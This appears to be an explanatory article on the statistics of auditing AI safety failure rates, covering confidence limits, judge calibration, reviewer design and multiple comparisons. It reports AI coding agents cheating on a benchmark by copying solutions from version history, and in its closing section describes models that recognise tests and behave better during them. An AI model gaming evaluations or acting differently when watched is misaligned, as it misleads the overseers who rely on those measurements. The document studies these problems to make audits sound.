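Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples, but it requires human labels for a random sample of the outputs under audit. Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased if the labelled set has a different error rate from those outputs, while the Rogan-Gladen correction stays valid as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets. Prediction-powered inference therefore suits an auditor who can label a fresh random sample, and the Rogan-Gladen correction one who has labelled failures from earlier work.

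A judge's sensitivity and specificity on one system's output may not carry over to another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured Se + Sp − 1 for the judge Mistral Large on biology questions and found 0.38 for answers from one model and 0.09 for answers from another. Any error in the assumed sensitivity or specificity gets divided by this number, so a small value magnifies the error. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same calibration for two models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

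Human labels are often more useful in a direct audit than in calibrating a judge. Choi and colleagues compared the two uses for 56 pairings of a judge with a model on the text benchmark MMLU-Pro. Using the judge would have saved human labels in only 6 pairings, even with unlimited free verdicts, and in none on a benchmark with images. A judge's high accuracy was a poor guide to whether it would save labels. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but calibrating it would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. Most of those answers were correct, so a judge could be highly accurate by accepting nearly all of them.

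### Double review and adjudication

If a conversation counts as faulty whenever either of two reviewers marks it, and each catches 80% of failures with independent misses, their combined sensitivity is 96%. This rule also combines their false alarms, which lowers a specificity of 98% to 96%. A third reviewer can remove most of these false alarms by deciding the cases where the first two disagree.

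Reviewers' misses are rarely independent, since a subtle failure is hard for everyone to spot. In Mohl and colleagues' results, two language-model scanners had sensitivities of 70% and 42% for visible answers. Together they would have caught 83% if their misses were independent, but they caught 75%. For tool failures, their combined sensitivity was 78%, about what independence predicts.

Adjudication also misses errors that reviewers share. Kim's two raters agreed on 52 of 60 answers and resolved the other 8, but this could not correct any answer they had both misjudged in the same way. Reviewers need to work without seeing each other's labels or the judge's. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form showed the judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this pulls people towards that verdict. Mohl and colleagues' graders could also see the scanners'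 output during the test, so the measured agreement may be too high.

Two reviewers can get a lower upper limit by reading different conversations than by both reading the same ones. Suppose each has a sensitivity of 80%. If both read the same 50 conversations and find no errors, their combined sensitivity is 96%, assuming they miss errors independently, and the upper limit is 5.8% / 0.96, or 6.1%. If they split 100 conversations between them and find no errors, the limit is 2.95% / 0.8, or 3.7%, for the same amount of reading.

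That comparison takes the 80% as known, and double review is one way to measure it. The share of the first reviewer's confirmed failures that the second reviewer also caught is an estimate of the second reviewer's sensitivity, though it is too high if both tend to miss the same kinds of failure. A reasonable plan is to read most conversations once, have a second person confirm every apparent failure, and have two people read a random subset. If the subset contains no failures, it can't be used to estimate sensitivity, and the auditor has to plant some or use failures from earlier audits.

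## How to state and check a claim about a safety failure rate

"No failures found in 50 reviews" can be true and still mislead, because readers will fill in for themselves which conversations it covers and what counted as a failure. A version that somebody else could check would read:

> Version 3.2 of the chatbot had 20,000 conversations with the public in March 2026. Reviewers read 50 of them, chosen at random. A conversation counted as a failure if the user mentioned suicide and the chatbot gave no crisis hotline number. The reviewers found 0 failures. The one-sided exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 5.8%, or about 1,160 of the 20,000 conversations, assuming the reviewers missed no failures.

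Writing the claim out like this can expose a weak audit. Suppose users mention suicide in only 2% of conversations, or 400 of the 20,000. The failure can only happen in those 400, so an upper limit of 1,160 failures is correct but useless. A random sample of 50 would contain about one relevant conversation on average, and 36% of such samples would contain none. If the reviewers had drawn their 50 from the 400 relevant conversations and found no failures, the upper limit would have been about 23.

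The definition of a failure can change the rate as much as the system does. *When Agent Metrics Measure Different Things* (Creadore and Woakz, 2026) reports an audit of the records of Praxa, a company that builds AI agents. One test report listed zero "gating" failures, although 27 of its 139 cases had failed, because the developers had exempted known gaps from the gate. Both counts were correct, but the software's failure rate in that test was 27 out of 139.

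In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) looked for passes that AI agents had not earned, for example because the agent had copied the solution from a project's version history. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex passed 104 programming tasks in one benchmark. Two of those passes (1.9%) were confirmed cheating. Another 29 were undeserved, but there was not enough evidence of deliberate cheating. Including them raises the rate to 29.8%.

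The counts also need to refer to the same unit. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. The exact 95% interval for the share of prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which matters more to users because they receive responses. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures from AI developers and found only one measure with both an exact count of harmful results and an exact total.

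### Below the threshold, above it, or undecided

Suppose the company has promised a failure rate below 10%. An audit shows that the company kept its promise if the one-sided 95% upper limit is below 10%, and that it broke its promise if the one-sided 95% lower limit is above 10%. Otherwise, the audit is inconclusive. The auditor can use both limits at 95% without splitting the 5% chance of error between them, because only one of the two verdicts can be wrong for any given true rate.

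With exact limits, an audit of 50 gives these verdicts:

| Failures in 50 | Threshold of 5% | Threshold of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | undecided | shown to be below |
| 2 to 5 | undecided | undecided |
| 6 to 9 | shown to be above | undecided |
| 10 or more | shown to be above | shown to be above |

With a threshold of 5%, 50 reviews are too few to conclude that the chatbot's failure rate is below the threshold, even if they find no failures. Six failures are enough to conclude that it is above. The observed rate alone doesn't settle the question, since one failure in 50 (2%) and three in 50 (6%) both leave it undecided.

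When a result is undecided, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. If a review finds three failures in 50, a regulator who requires proof of safety before release would block the chatbot, while a court that requires proof of a broken promise before imposing a fine would not fine the company. Either rule can be reasonable, but the regulator or court should set the rule and the threshold before the review. Otherwise, the side that dislikes the result will argue for the other rule.

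### From a limit to a number of people

Percentages can make it hard to see how many people a failure might affect. If the chatbot has a million conversations a month, a limit of 5.8% corresponds to about 58,000 failures a month. A developer should publish that number of failures next to the limit, along with the assumed volume of use.

The 58,000 is the highest figure still plausible at 95% confidence after the audit, not a forecast, and the true number could be zero. A forecast needs a best estimate of the rate, which depends heavily on the prior when the audit finds no failures. The average of the updated distribution is 1.9% with a uniform prior, or about 19,000 failures a month, and 1.0% with the Jeffreys prior, or about 9,800.

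A service can also have more failures than a limit on the rate implies, particularly when its volume is small. If the true rate were exactly 5.8%, a service with 100 conversations a week would average about six failures, but by chance it would have ten or more in about one week out of fifteen.

### Comparing two systems

Suppose reviewers find 3 failures in 50 conversations with the old chatbot and 0 in 50 with its replacement. The observed rate has fallen from 6% to zero, but chance could explain the drop. If the replacement changed nothing and three of the 100 conversations were going to fail anyway, all three would be in the old chatbot's half about 12% of the time.

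An interval for the difference makes the same point and also indicates how large an improvement is possible. Newcombe published a method for this in 1998 that combines the two separate Wilson intervals. Peer and Azriel (2023), in *Optimal confidence interval for the difference between proportions*, report that Newcombe compared eleven methods and that this one, the "hybrid score" interval, performed well. If the old system has an observed rate $\hat{p}_1$ with Wilson limits $l_1$ and $u_1$, and the new one has $\hat{p}_2$ with limits $l_2$ and $u_2$, the interval for the difference runs from

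$$(\hat{p}_1-\hat{p}_2)-\sqrt{(\hat{p}_1-l_1)^2+(u_2-\hat{p}_2)^2}$$

to

$$(\hat{p}_1-\hat{p}_2)+\sqrt{(u_1-\hat{p}_1)^2+(\hat{p}_2-l_2)^2}$$

The improvement is smallest if the old system's true failure rate is below its estimate and the new system's is above its estimate, so the lower limit for the improvement uses the old system's lower Wilson limit and the new system's upper one. The distance from each estimate to its limit is roughly z standard errors, and the formula adds the squares of these distances because the variances of independent estimates add. Subtracting one limit from the other would assume that both estimates were off by the full distance at once.

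The Wilson interval is 2.1% to 16.2% for the old chatbot and 0% to 7.1% for the new one. In percentage points, the interval for the improvement runs from 6 − √(3.94² + 7.13²), or −2.1, to 6 + 10.2, or 16.2. The replacement may have removed a failure that affected 16% of conversations, or it may be two points worse. The audits have not shown that the new chatbot is safer, or that the two are equally safe. If the same rates had appeared in samples of 100 (6 failures and 0), the interval for the improvement would have been entirely above zero.

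Two Wilson intervals can overlap even when the difference between the rates is statistically significant, so checking for overlap can't replace this calculation. If the old chatbot had 5 failures in 50, its interval would be 4.3% to 21.4%, which overlaps with the new one's 0% to 7.1%. But Newcombe's interval for the difference would be 0.9 to 21.4 percentage points, which excludes zero, so the improvement would be statistically significant at 95% confidence.

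Other methods also give intervals that include zero for the 3 and 0 failures, but the widths vary a lot. The Wald interval for the difference is −0.6 to 12.6 points. Agresti and Caffo's method, which adds one failure and one non-failure to each sample before using the Wald formula, gives −2.4 to 13.9. *The Elliptically Optimal Confidence Interval* (Mohammed, 2026) proposes a method that gives about −13 to 25. This method uses the two rates only to calculate their difference, so it would give the same interval for 25 and 22 failures in 50, where chance variation is much larger. Mohammed acknowledges that its coverage is too high when both rates are extreme, which rules it out for most safety audits. For samples of fewer than 15, Peer and Azriel calculated intervals with guaranteed coverage that are 1.5% to 5% shorter than those of the best existing method.

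All these methods assume two independent samples. If testers give both systems the same prompts, the evidence of a difference comes from the prompts on which the systems' results differ. Luo and colleagues compared two of Anthropic's models, Opus 4.7 and the newer Fable 5, on 49 tasks that both had passed. On 25 tasks only Fable 5 had cheated, and on 1 task only Opus 4.7 had. If neither model were more inclined to cheat on these tasks, the chance of a split at least this uneven would be less than one in a million. The comparison also favoured Fable 5, which had one attempt at each task, while Opus 4.7 had three and was counted as cheating if any of them was a dishonest pass.

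### Twenty types of failure

Safety evaluations usually cover many kinds of harm. Suppose testers check 20 failure types, each with 50 separate prompts, and calculate a 95% interval for each type. If the coverage is exactly 95%, on average one of the 20 intervals will miss its true rate, and the chance that at least one misses is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Luo and colleagues published 29 intervals for confirmed cheating, so one or two of them probably miss, and the intervals don't show which ones.

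A reader who cares about only one type, and chose it before seeing the results, can use that type's interval unchanged. A claim that all 20 rates are below their limits needs wider intervals. For a type with no failures in 50 reviews, Bonferroni's correction raises the exact upper limit from 5.8% to 11.3%.

Reporting only the best result is worse than reporting all 20 without a correction. Suppose every type has a true failure rate of 6%. Any one type has a 4.5% chance of producing no failures in 50 prompts, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 60%. A developer who publishes that type alone, with its limit of 5.8%, will therefore make a false claim in most such evaluations. (This can only happen for types with true rates above 5.8%. The exact limit from 50 reviews is never lower than that, so it cannot be wrong for a rarer failure, however many types the testers try.)

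Selection can also make failure types with the same true rate look different. If all 20 types have a true rate of 2%, at least one will almost certainly show no failures, and there is an 80% chance that another will show three or more. A report on the "strongest" and "weakest" areas would then compare two types with identical rates. Newcombe's interval does not correct for this, because it is valid only if the auditor picked the pair before seeing the counts. The auditor can avoid the problem by listing the failure types in advance and publishing the count for every one.

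### Reading published audits

*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026), a benchmark of how well language models know their own limits, relies on automatic labels. Wang checked 420 of them by hand and reported a "genuine error rate" of 0.24%, or 1 error in 420, which gives a Wilson interval of 0.04% to 1.3%. Wang found about 42 wrong or disputed labels in total, but classified 40 as parsing errors, where the software had misread a model's answer, and one as ambiguous. A misread answer still produces a wrong label, so the relevant rate for anyone using the scores is about 10%, with an interval of 7.5% to 13.2%.

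Pooling the 420 labels is also a problem. Of these, 220 were the complete set for one experiment, and the other 200 came from five experiments, with 25 or 50 from each. The one genuine error was among the 50 from the first experiment, which used 5,000 questions. The result for that experiment is 1 in 50, with an interval of 0.35% to 10.5%, and the error-free results from the other experiments don't narrow it. An error rate of a fraction of a percent also depends heavily on whose judgement counts as correct, since five people who labelled 600 items in a separate check were unanimous on only 85.5% of them.

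Pan and colleagues audited 756 steps from the video benchmark *EgoIntent* against seven criteria, one of which limited each step to 10 seconds. No step in the sample exceeded the limit, so the Wilson interval for the share of steps within the limit is 99.49% to 100%. This interval is calculated correctly but is unnecessary, because the auditors had chosen the sample to cover eight ranges of duration. They therefore already knew the length of all 3,014 steps in the benchmark and could have counted those over 10 seconds.

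The other criteria did need human judgement, and the audit of those was more careful than many small audits. Pan and colleagues drew the sample with a recorded random seed before seeing any results, and three experts who had not written the annotations judged each step independently. Pan and colleagues also called their intervals descriptive, because steps from the same video are related. The annotators then corrected all 32 faulty steps in the sample. At the same rate, the other 2,258 steps in the benchmark would contain about 95 more faulty ones if nobody revised them.

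Luo and colleagues' intervals for cheating on SWE-bench Pro, the programming benchmark mentioned above, look decisive:

| Model | Tasks with confirmed cheating | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 36 of 49 | 59.7% to 83.8% |
| Fable 5.1 | 4 of 36 | 4.4% to 25.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 96 | 0% to 3.85% |

These intervals account only for chance variation between tasks. The agents also worked under different conditions, and whether one could copy a solution depended partly on whether it had access to the version history and the internet. Luo and colleagues therefore call their comparisons descriptive and do not credit the low recent rates to better alignment. The totals also include only tasks that a model passed, so a task drops out of the count if a model stops cheating and fails it. They found that this explained little of Fable 5.1's lower cheating rate, since on the 36 tasks that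 both versions passed, Fable 5 had cheated on 24 and Fable 5.1 on 4.

Language models had judged which passes were dishonest. To test these judgments, two of the researchers labelled 39 attempts themselves. They agreed with each other on 31, and the models matched them on all 31. The Wilson interval for the models' agreement with them is 89% to 100%, but it covers only the clear cases, because it leaves out the eight attempts on which the researchers disagreed.

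In the Praxa audit, Creadore and Woakz examined an internal document describing seven simulated outages in which the software failed to record that it was about to make a change. The existing version made the change anyway in all seven cases, and a proposed fix did so in none. The Wilson intervals are 65% to 100% and 0% to 35%, and Newcombe's interval for the difference is 50 to 100 percentage points. Creadore and Woakz recalculated the Wilson intervals and confirmed them. Although these results are overwhelming evidence by the usual standards, they declined to draw any conclusion about safety in production.

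Their reason was that they could not verify any sampling design. Somebody had chosen the seven cases, and nothing connected them to the outages customers would experience. The tests were also deterministic, so repeating them would presumably give 7 and 0 every time, leaving no chance variation for an interval to measure. The results show that the fix works in those seven situations, which is useful to an engineer, but no formula can derive a failure rate from them.

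### What a clean test can prove about common and rare harms

In red-team tests, people try to provoke harmful answers from a model. Kaur's way of weighing a clean run of 520 prompts, which compares a harm rate with half that rate, also works for rarer harms and for a run with one harmful answer. (Kaur chose half because safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction.) Each factor in the table is the number of times likelier the result is at the favoured rate than at the other:

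| Higher rate | Chance of a clean run at that rate | A clean run favours | One harmful answer favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | the lower rate, by a factor of 14 | the lower rate, by a factor of 6.8 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | the lower rate, by a factor of 1.3 | the higher rate, by a factor of 1.5 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | the lower rate, by a factor of 1.03 | the higher rate, by a factor of 1.9 |

Kaur concludes that tests of this size are adequate for common harms and far too small for rare ones. A test needs 29,956 prompts to keep the chance of a clean run below 5% when the harm rate is 0.01%, and 299,572 when it is 0.001%. The exact upper limit after 520 clean prompts is 0.57% whatever the true harm rate, and Kaur thinks a developer should claim nothing more than that for a rare harm.

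The paper also states that at a harm rate of 1%, a clean run is stronger evidence than one observed harm, by a factor of 1.4 on a logarithmic scale. Both results favour the safer hypothesis at these rates, since a model with a 1% rate would produce about five harmful answers in 520 and one with a 0.5% rate between two and three. A single harmful answer counts against the model only when the higher rate is below about 0.27%, as Kaur notes later in the paper.

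The choice to compare a rate with half that rate affects the argument quite a lot for common harms, but hardly matters for rare ones. If the alternative to 1% is 0.1% instead of 0.5%, a clean run of 520 prompts favours the lower rate by a factor of about 110 instead of 14. But even if the alternative to 0.1% is a model that never causes harm, the same clean run favours it by a factor of only 1.7. The pessimistic part of Kaur's conclusion therefore depends less on this choice.

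The optimistic half also depends on the prompts being independent, but test sets often contain many variants of a few templates. Suppose the 520 prompts came from about 21 templates with 25 variants each, and the correlation within a template was 0.1. Under the beta-binomial model that Kaur recommends for such data, the chance of seeing no harmful responses at a harm rate of 1% rises from 0.5% to between 7% and 8%, which is above the 5% standard that the test seemed to meet easily.

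A more skilful test can provide stronger evidence than a longer one. Kaur imagines a red-team campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, that favours safety by a factor of nine, as much as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. These percentages are invented, and real values are hard to obtain. Testers can estimate the first by attacking a model known to be unsafe, but developers seldom report doing this. Estimating the second requires models already known to be safe. A campaign counts as one trial even if the expert sends a hundred messages, because each message builds on earlier answers.

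A single harmful answer can also matter regardless of the failure rate. If testers can reproduce it, it proves that the model is capable of the harm, which may be all a regulator needs to know if the harm is catastrophic. No number of clean answers can prove that a model is incapable of it.

### What no interval covers

A limit calculated from test prompts applies only to those prompts and others like them. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real messages to chatbots and found that the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. The real messages came from ordinary use, and a deliberate attacker might write something much closer to a test prompt, so this finding does not prove that the tests are unrealistic. But a developer has to justify applying the test result to real use. Suppose 90% of real use resembles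 the test and has a failure rate of at most 1%. If nobody has tested anything like the other 10%, all of it could fail, and the overall rate could be as high as 10.9%.

A sound limit on a failure rate may no longer hold after a model is updated. On SWE-bench Pro, the rate of confirmed cheating rose from 24% for Opus 4.7 to 73% for Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. The test conditions may explain part of those changes, but a customer would notice them whatever the cause. An interval for Fable 5 would have been far too high for the models before and after it. Wang similarly warns that results for the models tested in 2026 may not hold for updated versions.

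The hardest case is a model that recognises a test and behaves better during it. If it always recognises the test and never fails during it, the run will be clean whatever the failure rate in real use, and 100,000 clean prompts are no better as evidence than ten. If it recognises 80% of test prompts and never fails on those, the measured rate is a fifth of the real one, and the limit of 0.57% after 520 clean prompts should be 2.9%. This correction requires knowing how often the model recognises a test, which can't be learned from a larger sample of the same prompts. Drawing conversations from the records of real use, as in the audit of 50, avoids much of the problem, because the chatbot answered those users before anybody chose their conversations for review.
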